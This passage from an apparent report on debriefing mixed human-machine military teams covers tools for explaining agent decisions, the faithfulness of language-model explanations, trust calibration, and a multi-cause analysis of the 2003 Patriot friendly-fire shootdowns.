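The AAR/AI group did significantly better on both measures, so it wasn't just reporting more of everything. More people in that group found each of the ten flaws. Khanna and colleagues write that people in the group were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw, but this figure is an odds ratio. Recall was roughly three times as high, which is still a large improvement.

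In absolute terms, people using the procedure did poorly. They missed more than three quarters of the flaws, and fewer than one in five of their reports added a flaw to their score. The second figure slightly understates their precision, because someone who reported the same flaw three times got credit only once. But the task was also easier than a real review would be. The researchers had exaggerated some flaws after finding that people in trial runs rarely noticed the subtle ones, and they told participants in advance that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems.

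The AAR/AI group also spent significantly longer on the task, so some of its advantage may come from the extra time rather than the particular questions. This may not matter much in practice, since a procedure that makes people look longer is useful, but a squadron with an hour for its debrief would want to know how much the questions themselves help.

Participants who labeled flaws by concept, such as "bad prediction" or "nexus health calculation," tended to score higher than those who used labels such as "problem2." The correlations were moderate, at about 0.45 to 0.54, and more capable people may have chosen better labels. Still, asking a crew to name the type of flaw takes almost no effort.

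The main limitation for a mixed team is that everyone in these studies only watched the agent. They hadn't given it an order, misread its display or taken control from it, so their own conduct wasn't under review. A team could use the Oregon State procedure within its review to go through the machine's most important decisions, but the procedure doesn't replace the rest of the discussion.

### Asking a language model about the mission

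A search-tree diagram suits a game with a few dozen rounds. For a longer mission, people may prefer to ask questions in ordinary language, as the Air Force hopes its pilots will. The After-Action Explanation tool, which Gu and colleagues built at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, lets people ask such questions about a task in which a person and a software agent have 15 minutes to build a house together in the video game Minecraft.

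The tool plays two videos side by side, one from the person's viewpoint and one from the agent's, with marks on the timeline where the agent made decisions. It also uses two files. The *mission context* file, which someone writes beforehand, describes the task, what each teammate can do and how the agent makes decisions. The *mission timeline* file lists the mission's events, when each happened and what the agents were doing. The user types questions to the language model GPT-4. With each question, GPT-4 receives both files and the point at which the user has paused the video, but not the video itself.

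The agent follows a decision tree with five phases and moves to a later phase when enough of the house is finished. At each event, the log stores the phase, the active branches of the tree and the agent's decision. Only the person can place blocks, so the agent fetches and makes things.

In the paper's example, the person sees on the video that the agent kept chopping wood when the person was already carrying enough for the whole house. The person asks which phase the agent was in. The example ends there, but suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent was in its first phase, which lasts until the house is 20 percent complete, and the house was at 12 percent. The wood in the person's pack didn't count because none of it was in the walls yet. The person now knows to place some blocks early, and a developer might make the agent check the person's pack before it chops.

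Suppose the agent was stuck between two trees and could only hack at them. Anyone watching the video would notice. But if the timeline contained only "mining" entries, the language model could not distinguish this from ordinary work. It might well answer from the context file, which describes how the agent is *supposed* to decide, and tell the person about phases and thresholds that would not explain what happened on the mission.

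The paper proposes a user study but doesn't report one. Participants would build a house three times and review each attempt either with or without the tool. The researchers would add random faults to the agent's perception, decisions or actions and see whether people noticed. No results from such a study appear to have been published by December 2026, nor have any from the prototype assistant that the laboratory gave the Air Force in July.

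### Clear answers and correct ones

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports the causes that produced the action. One that sounds plausible but isn't faithful can do harm in a debrief, because people see no reason to check an explanation that reads well. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations made people rely too much on automation, and others in which they raised trust without telling people anything meaningful.

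Early attempts to have language models explain robots' actions ran into this problem. In *Explaining Autonomy*, Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) had a program search a robot's logs for relevant passages and pass them to a language model, which wrote the explanation. The robot had completed a navigation test from a European robotics competition, and technical users rated the explanations in a questionnaire. According to Gu and colleagues, the explanations were clear but not consistently accurate, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers had also found significant problems with accuracy.

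Ratings are a weak test of faithfulness because people who don't know why the robot stopped can judge only whether the answer is convincing. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by arranging 20 situations that might need explaining while a household robot ran errands in a studio apartment. They put obstacles in its way, left it plugged into its charger, or enabled a joystick that overrode its automatic driving. With three versions of each errand and three ways of asking about it, they had 180 questions to which they knew the answers.

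The researchers compared three systems. In the simplest, one language model read all the logs. The second had a separate explainer for each part of the robot, such as navigation or speech, and a language model merged all their outputs. The third, HEXAR, used the same explainers but first chose the one that fitted the question, usually by checking which part of the robot had failed.

| | One model reads all logs | All explainers, merged | HEXAR |
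|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contains the true cause | 73% | 92% | 97% |
| Answer contains a false statement | 28% | 32% | 7% |
| True cause and nothing false | 66% | 67% | 93% |
| Average time to answer | 7.9 s | 10.1 s | 1.7 s |

The merged explanations are the most worrying. They contained the true cause 92 percent of the time but were entirely correct only 67 percent of the time, so a quarter of them combined the true cause with something false. When the robot failed to fetch a coffee because it was charging, the merged explanation included that reason but also a false one, that the robot's plan had been wrong. A crew that checked the part about charging would find it true, probably believe the rest, and might then spend time fixing a planner that worked.

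Extra information seems to have caused much of the trouble. The planning explainer tended to report faults in plans that had none, and the merging step passed them on. This suggests that a debriefing tool should give a language model only the part of the log relevant to the question.

HEXAR was tested under favorable conditions. It had to choose among only five parts of the robot, and each situation had one main cause, so picking the right explainer was easy. It did so 179 times out of 180. A scout that loses its link just as it mistakes a bush for a person would be a harder case. The people who graded the answers were also co-authors, although they didn't know which system had written which answer and almost always agreed. All three systems used a language model small enough to run on a home computer. A leading model from late 2026 might do much better than 73 percent with the same logs,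 but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with one.

### Rules, search trees and neural networks

How far a team can get depends on how the machine makes its decisions. Some kinds leave a trail that a reviewer can follow.

| Type of agent | What the log can hold | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules or a decision tree | The rule or branch behind each action | Whether its inputs were right |
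| Search with learned predictions, as in Tug of War | The options it compared, the outcomes it predicted and their scores | Where the scores came from |
| Neural network that turns images into steering | The images, the steering and the network's version | What in the image mattered |
| Network that writes out its reasoning before acting | The written reasoning as well | Whether the reasoning affected the action |

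If a machine follows fixed rules, the explanation can simply be a list of the rules it applied. MYCIN, an early AI system, produced traces of this kind, and the National Academies report that they improved both trust and understanding. But the traces could be long and often contained more than anyone had asked for. A trace of four hundred rules would be only slightly more useful in a debrief than the code itself.

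The Tug of War agent combines a search tree with a neural network. Dodge and colleagues point out that the full tree is a complete record of how the agent reached each decision, though it is too large to show in full. But the neural network produces the scores at the ends of the branches, and no diagram shows how it arrived at them. One student asked, "Where does the % come from?", a question nobody could have answered from the tree.

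Many working robots combine neural networks with fixed rules. The scout's neural network labeled the bush as a person, and a fixed rule stopped the robot. The crew can verify the rule exactly, but they may never learn why the network mislabeled the bush. For most purposes, knowing the rule is enough, because it leads them to the detection, and they can see on the video that it was wrong.

Robots that write out their reasoning are harder to review than they look. A *vision-language-action model* is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and some of these models first write a few sentences about the scene. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examines whether this text helps produce the movement or merely accompanies it. The paper distinguishes behavioral faithfulness, which researchers can assess from the recorded text and actions, from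 mechanistic faithfulness, which requires them to intervene. For example, an engineer could change "pedestrian ahead" to "road clear" in the text and see whether the robot still brakes. If it does, the sentence about the pedestrian probably didn't cause the braking.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that needs no access to the machine's internals. An observer, either a person or a program, sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a slightly different one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. If the explanation is faithful, the predictions should improve. The paper finds that language models' explanations of their own answers do improve the predictions. That is encouraging, but in the Lincoln Laboratory tool and the household robot, the language model was explaining a different program from the outside, which is a separate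 problem.

The test also works well in a debrief. A crew that hears "it took the bush for a person" should be able to predict that the robot will stop at a similar bush tomorrow and drive on once someone has cut the bush down. An explanation that doesn't help them predict what the robot will do in either case isn't much use to them, even if it is true.

### Running the case again

The most direct way to find out what the machine would have done in different circumstances is to run its software again with something changed, which researchers call a *counterfactual* re-run. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses the re-runs. The model controls a driving simulator through a few commands, including REMOVE, which takes a vehicle out of the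 scene, and WHATIF, which makes a vehicle act differently from a chosen moment. After each re-run, the model writes a provisional explanation and decides whether to try another change, for up to ten rounds.

In one scenario, a user asks why a car moved into the left lane. When the simulator kept the car in its original lane, it had to slow down sharply because another vehicle was merging in front of it. When the simulator prevented the other vehicle from merging, or removed it, the car stayed where it was. The merging vehicle therefore caused the lane change, and a third vehicle nearby had little to do with it. Someone with only the original recording could have guessed this but not confirmed it.

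Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten scenarios. Another language model compared each explanation with an expert's and graded it from 1 to 5 for correctness. With re-runs, the average grade rose by 0.23 to 0.64 points for all five models, and the best average rose from 3.59 to 4.23.

The comparison favors the re-runs, though, because AXIS wrote an explanation after every round and the researchers counted the one with the best grades, whereas a model working without the simulator had a single attempt. The gains were also small compared with the uncertainty in the averages, about 0.3 points. For three of the five models, the grading model was worse at predicting the car's next action when it used explanations written with re-runs. For now, the lane-change example is a better argument for re-runs than the grades are. The researchers plan a study with human participants.

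An engineer can re-run a real mission by feeding the recorded inputs back into the decision software, changing one of them, and looking at the next decision. This needs no simulator, but it is valid only up to that decision. If the robot now drives on instead of stopping, for example, the recording won't contain what its cameras would have captured next. To go further, the engineer needs a simulator that imitates the terrain and everyone else's reactions, and both imitations are guesses.

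Changing one input at a time can also mislead. The scout had two reasons to stop, and this invented set of re-runs tries each combination:

| Re-run | Person detected? | Radio link | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | Yes (a bush) | Lost | Stops |
| Detection removed | No | Lost | Stops |
| Link restored | Yes (a bush) | Working | Stops |
| Both changed | No | Working | Drives on |

Either the bush or the link was enough to stop the robot, so an engineer who changed only one at a time would see it stop both times and might conclude that neither had mattered. The team has to deal with both, or the robot will stop there again. Ten possible causes can be combined in over a thousand ways, so somebody who knows the program has to choose the likely combinations.

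The engineer should also repeat the run with nothing changed, because some software makes random choices or depends on the exact timing of its inputs, so it won't always do the same thing twice. If the robot stops in 18 of 20 unchanged runs and in 3 of 20 without the false detection, the engineer can conclude only that the detection made a stop much more likely. If it stops in only 9 of the 20 unchanged runs, the engineer may have the wrong software version, the wrong settings or a poor simulator, and shouldn't trust the altered runs until someone finds out why.

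### Checking an explanation in the debrief

Most questions in a debrief don't justify a re-run. A facilitator can test an explanation more cheaply, whether it comes from a language model or from a company representative:

- Ask for the log entry, with its time, behind each claim. A claim without one is a guess, and the notes should record it as a guess.
- Check every claim in the answer separately, since a true cause can arrive with a false one attached.
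- Ask which claims describe this mission and which describe how the software normally works.
- Ask the tool something that the log can't answer, such as what the driver was looking at. If it answers anyway, treat its other answers with more suspicion.
- Have the crew use the explanation to predict what the machine would do in a slightly different case, and write the prediction down before anyone runs that case.

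An accurate log citation can still leave out part of the explanation. The scout's log has genuine entries for both the bush and the lost link, and a language model could cite either one accurately while omitting the other. The facilitator therefore has to ask what else was happening in the same few seconds, and someone should read that part of the log directly.

When pilots have dozens of questions, the team can answer most of them from the log and save re-runs for the two or three decisions that changed the outcome. An engineer may need until the next day to set up the re-runs. If so, the debrief should leave the causes of those decisions open, because once the group has agreed on a plausible explanation, a correction the next day may not reach everyone who heard it.

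## Leading the discussion and reviewing trust in the machine

Once someone has worked out why the machine acted as it did, somebody has to explain it to the group and answer questions. Several people, or a language model, could do this, but each has only part of the information.

### Who speaks for the machine

Suppose the robotic scout is watching its road junction when a truck drives through and nobody reports it. The software classified the truck as a vehicle with a confidence of 0.45, but it alerts the operator only at 0.50 or above.

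The operator can tell the group that no alert appeared and that they were looking at another camera at the time. A software engineer can find the 0.45 in the log and explain the setting. The facilitator can replay the video beside the operator's screen so everyone sees the truck pass while the screen stays blank. A language model with the right file can find the log entry in seconds.

| Speaker | What the speaker knows | What might bias the answer | Cost in time |
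|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The orders given, and what the operator saw and expected | Blaming the machine may spare the operator | Almost none |
| Software engineer | How the program turns inputs into actions | The engineer or an employer may have built it | Minutes per question; hours for a re-run |
| Facilitator with a replay | The order of events and what each screen displayed | The facilitator may already have a theory, and a schedule to keep | Long preparation, little during the meeting |
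| Language model | Whatever its files contain | Its suppliers chose the files and wrote its instructions | Seconds per answer, plus checking |

These entries are judgments, since nobody appears to have compared the four in a real review. They suggest that the operator should go first, the facilitator should then replay the event, and the engineer or the language model should explain the cause and point to the log entry. A language model's answers need the most checking because they can combine a true cause with a false one, as in the household-robot experiment. The facilitator should not explain the machine's behavior, because someone has to be free to challenge the explanation.

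Army researchers have tried a similar division of labor with human squads. *A Team Training Field Research Study* (Johnston, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) describes reviews in which infantry soldiers and their trainer first spent about 20 minutes reconstructing a simulated mission with maps and a replay. Specialists in casualty care, threat recognition, stress and teamwork then took turns discussing what they had noted during the exercise. An engineer could take a turn in the same way. But while the soldiers could correct a specialist who had misread them, the log is the only check on an engineer's account of the machine's behavior.

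Whoever speaks should describe what the machine did, not talk as if they were the machine. "I didn't think it was a truck" sounds like a complete answer, whereas "The software rated the truck at 0.45" leads people to ask who set the limit at 0.50.

### Guided team self-correction

Most reviews go through a mission in the order it happened, which is easy to follow. But the group can spend its time on whatever decided that day's outcome and miss habits that will cause trouble on a different mission. UCSD Department of Psychiatry's *Guided Team Self-Correction* lists both chronological debriefs and a focus on one scenario's outcome as signs that a team might benefit from another method.

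In guided team self-correction, a trained facilitator organizes the discussion by types of teamwork. The version developed for the U.S. Navy has four:

- *Information exchange* covers whether people passed on what others needed, preferably before anyone asked.
- *Communication delivery* covers whether their messages were clear, brief and complete.
- *Supporting behavior*, or backup, covers whether they noticed each other's errors and helped when someone was overloaded.
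- *Leadership and initiative* covers whether someone gave guidance and made the priorities clear.

For each type, the facilitator asks the team for a good example and then a bad one. The team works out what each problem led to, or could have led to, and agrees on a remedy. Considering what could have happened brings in near misses, which teams tend to skip when they discuss the outcome.

*Guided Team Self-Correction* (Smith-Jentsch, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, 2008) tested the method on Navy command and control teams. In the first study, of 25 teams, those that used the method developed more accurate mental models of teamwork than those that had the usual debrief. In the second, of 13 teams, those that used it worked together better and got better results. The usual debrief followed the order of events and involved the team less, so the studies can't separate the effect of the four headings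 from the effect of letting people talk more.

Flight controllers at NASA's Johnson Space Center have used both methods after three-hour simulated missions. The first 35 teams discussed events in order, and the next 34 used the four headings. Leaders raised about as many problems with either method. Team members raised fewer than one problem per debrief on average when they discussed events in order. With the headings, they raised many more and shared the speaking time more evenly, but debriefs took about 46 minutes instead of 30. The leaders who used the headings had just had a day and a half of training in that method, which may account for some of the difference.

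The Army's evidence is weaker. Johnston and colleagues gave four squads several days of training that included an adapted version of the method, and compared them with four squads that had one day of exercises and standard reviews. In the reviews after two live exercises, the trained squads showed 80 and 88 percent of the behaviors on a checklist, against 38 and 45 percent for the others. But one checklist item credited reviews for following the four teamwork headings, which gave the trained squads an advantage. The trained squads also treated simulated casualties better, though the review was only one part of their training.

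These teams consisted entirely of people. The following questions are a proposed extension to the robotic scout and appear to be untested.

| Heading | About the machine | About the people |
|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | Did it report what it detected without waiting for a request? | Did anyone who knew the bridge was out mark it on the robot's map? |
| Communication delivery | Did the alert reach the right screen in time, in words the operator understood? | Did the operator enter the order in a form the software could use? |
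| Supporting behavior | Did it ask for help when it was stuck? | Did anyone notice that it needed help before it asked? |
| Leadership and initiative | Did its settings match the commander's current priorities? | When the priorities changed, who was responsible for changing the settings? |

The missed truck belongs under information exchange, because the software had some evidence of a vehicle and didn't report it. The group can then discuss whether the operator would rather see doubtful detections, and how many false alarms would be acceptable. A group reviewing events in chronological order might never discuss this if the truck turned out to be harmless.

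The method relies on people volunteering examples, which a machine can't do, so someone should search the log before the meeting for one good and one bad example under each heading. The good examples matter because crews remember the time the robot got stuck much better than the nine times it drove around an obstacle without help. A crew that discusses only the failures will form too low an opinion of the machine.

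Mixed teams probably need the timeline as well as the headings, since people can't discuss how well they supported the robot until they know what it was doing. The Army squads used both, starting with the timeline. A team with only half an hour could reconstruct the main events and then discuss the one or two headings where the log shows the most trouble.

### Candor, rank and recordings

Before the replay starts, each person should spend two minutes writing down what they thought the machine was doing, what they expected it to do next, and why they took over or chose not to. The log contains what the operator's screen displayed but not what the operator noticed. After watching the truck cross the junction on a large screen, the operator may find it hard to remember how the scene looked at the time.

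This is also a proposal. The Army squads used the replay to help reconstruct events, and no experiment appears to have compared the two orders in a mixed team. One drawback is that people may feel caught out when the replay contradicts their notes. The facilitator can reduce this by treating each mismatch as a clue. If a driver wrote that the robot had stopped but the log shows it moving at 3 kilometers an hour, the driver's display may have been late or hard to read.

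Rank can also keep people quiet. Johnston and colleagues had trainers draw everyone into the discussion so that the squad leader didn't do most of the talking. In a mixed team, an engineer can have the same effect as a commander, because a private who thinks the robot hesitated is unlikely to argue with the person who wrote its software. It makes sense for the most junior operator to speak first and the commander and the engineer last.

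Soldiers in both groups of squads rated the atmosphere of their reviews about equally well, so the adapted method did not noticeably make the discussion feel more open. At NASA, the headings seemed to help a little, but the result was of borderline statistical significance. Flight controllers being formally assessed in the simulation found the debrief less open than their colleagues did, which is a good reason to keep reviews separate from qualification or promotion.

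Permanent recordings could have the same effect if people expect someone to use them in an assessment. The NASA debriefs don't show whether this happens, because the researchers recorded all of them. The danger is greater for a mixed team because its logs are more detailed. Anyone can now look up an operator's 1.4-second hesitation before taking control, which would once have gone unnoticed. If commanders hold such delays or takeovers against operators, the operators may take control too early or fail to step in when they should.

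The team needs the mission log, but it could leave the discussion unrecorded and write down its findings by event, without names. The facilitator should say at the start who can open each record and how long the unit will keep it. Nobody should promise secrecy that an accident investigator could override. A serious accident needs a separate investigation.

A crew can have a lively discussion of the robot's faults without being candid about their own mistakes, because criticizing a machine doesn't hurt anyone's feelings or career. If the crew has blamed every problem so far on the machine, the facilitator should ask what the people could have done about each one.

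### Measuring trust in two Army simulators

In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Lt. Cmdr. Mark Jbeily, a Navy tactics instructor, says that thorough debriefs about why a wingman acted a certain way help pilots trust each other. He adds that an uncrewed wingman may be dozens or even hundreds of miles away, where the pilot never sees it. Pilots may therefore learn most of what they know about its behavior from the debrief.

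To find out whether a review leaves people with the right amount of trust, a team has to measure that trust. The usual way is to ask people to rate their trust in the machine. Army researchers have looked for measures that would supplement these ratings or track trust during a mission without interrupting anyone.

For *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Team Trust Metrics* (2020), Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues combined ratings with gunnery scores, speech, facial expressions and wrist-sensor readings in a simulation of the Robotic Wingman. They recruited 48 West Point cadets, but technical problems, absences and lack of time reduced the final group to 24, in 12 pairs. One cadet in each pair drove the simulated robot and the other fired its gun. Brewer, a retired master sergeant, acted as their commander.

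The cadets had five minutes of instruction and a practice run, followed by two exercises with five engagements each. Targets stayed up for 100 seconds in the first exercise and 50 in the second. The average score was about 61 in the first and 65 in the second, but the difference was not significant. Every pair did the exercises in the same order, so practice may have made up for the shorter time.

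The cadets' average ratings for readiness, confidence and most kinds of trust fell between 5.3 and 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their trust in the weapon's automated features was lower, at 4.42 among the gunners and 4.63 among the drivers. In the second exercise, pairs that hit their targets sooner tended to trust these features more, with a correlation of −0.627. Schaefer and colleagues call this significant but print a p-value of 0.060, above the usual limit of 0.05. A correlation of that size in 12 pairs should give a p-value of about 0.03, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

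The researchers suggest that the cadets came to trust the weapon's automation by using it successfully. But cadets who already trusted it may have used it more readily, or good gunners may have been both faster and more confident. In any case, as at Fort Benning, the result doesn't show that the trust was deserved.

The wrist sensors were disappointing. The researchers trained a program to tell from the readings whether a cadet was engaging a target. Its best version relied on the movement of the gunner's wrist and was right about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If the sensors can barely detect that someone is shooting, a facilitator shouldn't use them to judge whether that person trusts the gun.

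In *Potential Indicators of Team Trust*, Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023) searched much more widely, examining about 300 measures of heart activity, breathing, brain signals, eyes, speech and behavior. Seven experienced soldiers spent two weeks in a simulator, controlling one crewed and two robotic vehicles through 17 scenarios of about an hour each. After each session they rated their trust in their teammates and in the automated aids, some of which recognized targets, sent out formations or took spoken commands.

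Some of the measures varied with trust, but not consistently. Average heart rate rose with trust in the machine as measured by one questionnaire (a correlation of 0.365) but was unrelated to trust as measured by another (−0.020). Crowell and colleagues write that heart rate fell as soldiers trusted their teammates more, but the correlation they report for teammates' trustworthiness is 0.043, which is practically zero. Soldiers who trusted the automation more used slightly fewer adjectives, perhaps because they relied on the shared map instead of describing things themselves. Trust was unrelated to how quickly a crew hit an enemy vehicle once it came into view.

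With so many measures and only seven people, some correlations will appear by chance. The researchers corrected for this in one of their analyses, and they describe the whole study as exploratory. The results don't justify putting heart monitors on a crew until someone replicates them with more people.

The soldiers' plain ratings are more useful for a review because they differed so much. After one scenario, their combined scores for trust in the automation ranged from 1.0 to 4.8 on a scale with a maximum of 5. The average was 2.9, which suggests moderate trust, although two crew members held nearly opposite views. The commander had the lowest score. If the commander had spoken first in a review, the soldier with the 4.8 might well have kept quiet.

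Both may have been right, since they had different jobs and relied on different functions. Kristin Schaefer-Lay, one of the researchers in the cadet study, says in the U.S. Army's account of it that rating scales have value but do "not explain the whole trust picture." A facilitator can learn more by asking each person what they rely on the machine to do, and under what conditions.

### Comparing trust with the machine's success rate

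Both groups of researchers want to calibrate trust, which can mean lowering it. Crowell and colleagues hope eventually to build systems that step in when trust becomes too low or too high. A team can already do a simple version of this in its review by asking about trust in a form it can compare with the log.

A trust rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with anything in the log. A better question for the scout's operator is, "Of the next ten vehicles that pass in these conditions, how many will the software mark?" In this invented example, the operator answered before seeing any results, and the team then counted how many vehicles the software had marked over several missions.

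| Conditions | Operator's estimate | Vehicles the software marked | Success rate | Operator's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 6 in 10 | 19 of 20 | 95% | Too low |
| Dusk | 7 in 10 | 14 of 20 | 70% | About right |
| Dust | 8 in 10 | 8 of 20 | 40% | Too high |
| All together | 7 in 10 | 41 of 60 | 68% | Appears about right |

The operator badly misjudges the software in two of the three conditions, although the operator's trust would look well calibrated from the bottom row alone. In daylight, the operator wastes effort double-checking software that misses one vehicle in 20, and in dust, the operator relies on it even though it misses more than half. Persuading this operator to trust the machine more would help in daylight and do harm in dust. The operator should learn to watch the video whenever there is dust and spend less time on it when the air is clear.

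The log doesn't record missed vehicles, so someone has to watch the video, or at least a sample of it, and count the vehicles that passed. The success rate in this table measures recall, so the team also has to count false alarms.

Twenty vehicles is also a small sample. A machine that marked 14 of 20 could have a true success rate from about 48 to 85 percent. One mission may supply only two or three vehicles in dust, so the team needs to add up results across missions. The team should restart the count after a software update that affects detection, because the earlier results came from a different version of the program.

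People's actions don't always match their estimates. The log can show how often the operator opened the video to check or took over by hand, as the crews at Fort Carson often did with vehicles they rated poorly. An operator who expects 8 correct detections in 10 but checks every one may not believe the estimate. Or the operator may have reasonably decided that missing even one vehicle on that road would be too serious a mistake. The log looks the same in both cases, so the facilitator has to ask why the operator checked.

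Everyone should write down their estimates privately before the discussion and again at the end. The review has probably improved the crew's calibration if the second set is closer to the success rates in the table, but not if people have only moved toward the commander's opinion.

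## Tracing an error to people, machine, interface or plan

When something goes wrong, operators may overlook the machine if they trust it too much, or suspect only the machine if they trust it too little. A set procedure makes it harder for a team to stop at the first explanation. The procedure below sorts errors into the fighter pilots' classes of perception, decision and execution, then asks where each error lay. It is a proposal that nobody appears to have tested in this form.

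1. State the outcome in one sentence that contains no cause.
2. Work backwards and list the points at which a different act would have changed that outcome. Include acts from before the mission, such as choosing a setting or writing an order.
3. Class each point as an error of perception, decision or execution.
4. Ask whether it lay with a person, the machine, the display or link between them, or the plan.
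5. Note how sure the team is that the different act would have helped, and on what evidence.

In the robotic scout example, the outcome was that a truck crossed the junction and the platoon received no report. The machine's software made a perception error when it rated the truck at only 0.45. The alert threshold of 0.50 was a decision in the plan. The operator made a perception error by looking at another camera. If the plan gave one operator two cameras to watch, that was also a decision in the plan.

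A better detector, a lower threshold or a glance at the right screen would each have prevented the error, so all three count as causes. Errors usually have several causes because teams build in safeguards against single failures, and harm tends to come when several safeguards fail together. Sometimes either of two causes is enough by itself, like the bush and the lost radio link that both stopped the scout on the hill. A group that insists on a single cause will often choose the one closest to the outcome, which tends to be an operator.

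In the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) explains why so many investigations end at the operator's decision. Investigators who trace a chain of events backward find it hard to identify an event that made the operator decide in a particular way. Display design or organizational habits may have shaped the decision, but neither is an event.

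McCarthy instead uses CAST, a nine-step method based on the work of the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. After establishing what happened physically, the investigator moves up through each level of control above the crew, asking whether anyone there had the job of preventing the accident, what those people knew, and why their decisions made sense to them. A squadron with an hour for its debrief can't do all nine steps, but it can ask these questions about every entry it has labeled "person."

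### The Patriot and the Tornado

The U.S. Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its crew's job is similar to supervising an uncrewed vehicle. A computer tracks objects by radar and classifies them. An operator has to authorize each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot's mission in Iraq was to destroy ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

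Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had studied Patriot since the 1970s, counts 11 engagements by U.S. Patriot units in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Nine were against ballistic missiles, and two, or 18 percent, were against friendly jets. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, puts the share of friendly fire at three in 12, or 25 percent. Its count includes a case in which the Patriot was the target, when an American F-16 pilot fired on a battery after its radar locked on to the jet.

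The first shooting happened before dawn on March 23, local time. A British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

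The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the official board of inquiry. The factors and effects in this table come from the board, and the two middle columns show the results of applying the procedure to them.

| What could have been different | Error | Where it lay | Effect, according to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
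| The Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about | Perception | Machine and display | A reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the shooting |
| Patriot's computer used broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world | Perception | Machine | The jet's descent met the criteria, which should have been tighter and based on Iraq's weapons |
| The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted IFF query | Execution | Link | This made the accident more likely |
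| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Perception | Link | A wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognize a friendly aircraft |
| The crew fired without waiting | Decision | Person | After a delay, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet |
| The rules let the crew fire on the computer's classification | Decision | Plan | The rules were too weak to protect friendly aircraft |
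| The route home took no account of where the Patriots were | Decision | Plan | The jet might have flown a different route |

An inquiry that blamed only the crew would have covered just one of the seven rows in this table. Even the crew's part is less simple than it looks, because the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. A replacement crew with the same training, rules and equipment might well have fired too.

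Blaming only the software would have missed the faulty IFF, the absent communications equipment, the route and the training. It could also have sent engineers looking for a malfunction, when the computer had applied its criteria correctly and the jet met them. Caplin (2004), a junior defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

Some of the board's judgments are less certain than others. It thought a power failure was the most likely reason the Tornado did not respond. If that failure also stopped the jet from answering unencrypted queries, loading the missing codes would have made no difference.

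The sources also disagree about how long the crew had. The board says about one minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. A crew with good communications might have used a minute to ask headquarters about the track. With less than ten seconds, it could do little more than accept or reject the computer's answer, so there would be little reason to list "person" in the table.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined more than the single accident and found three shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The air defense systems lacked a common picture of the sky. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq it engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

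Those last figures show why trusting the computer was so dangerous. Suppose Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. Over 41,000 sorties, that would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the missiles shown on the crews' screens would actually be friendly aircraft. Even if the computer was right about 9,999 friendly aircraft in 10,000, a crew would be wrong to fire on its classification alone.

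### The second shooting

Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that commanders wanted a second look before each shot after the Tornado shootdown. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Then the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and because of the precaution taken after the first accident, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile, but it did find a U.S. Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

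The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported U.S. Central Command's different account of that day, April 2. In that account, two batteries and the command center all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the center then ordered two missiles launched.

The two accounts classify the director's error differently. In Central Command's account, the director made a bad decision because of a false picture of the situation. In Hawley's account, the director never decided to fire and either did not know or forgot which mode the batteries were in. This is an error of perception that a clearer display might have prevented.

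The two accounts also suggest different lessons. Central Command's account suggests teaching operators that agreement between radars may be weak evidence of a real missile. *Machine Failing* reports that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, so two batteries might agree because they shared a fault. Hawley's account suggests changing the controls so that preparing to fire a missile cannot launch it. A log of the modes, orders and launches could show which account is right, but the public record does not, and the Defense Science Board says there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

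### How far back to go

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate what Vane saw as a lack of vigilance among Patriot operators. The researchers traced the problem to decisions other people had made years earlier.

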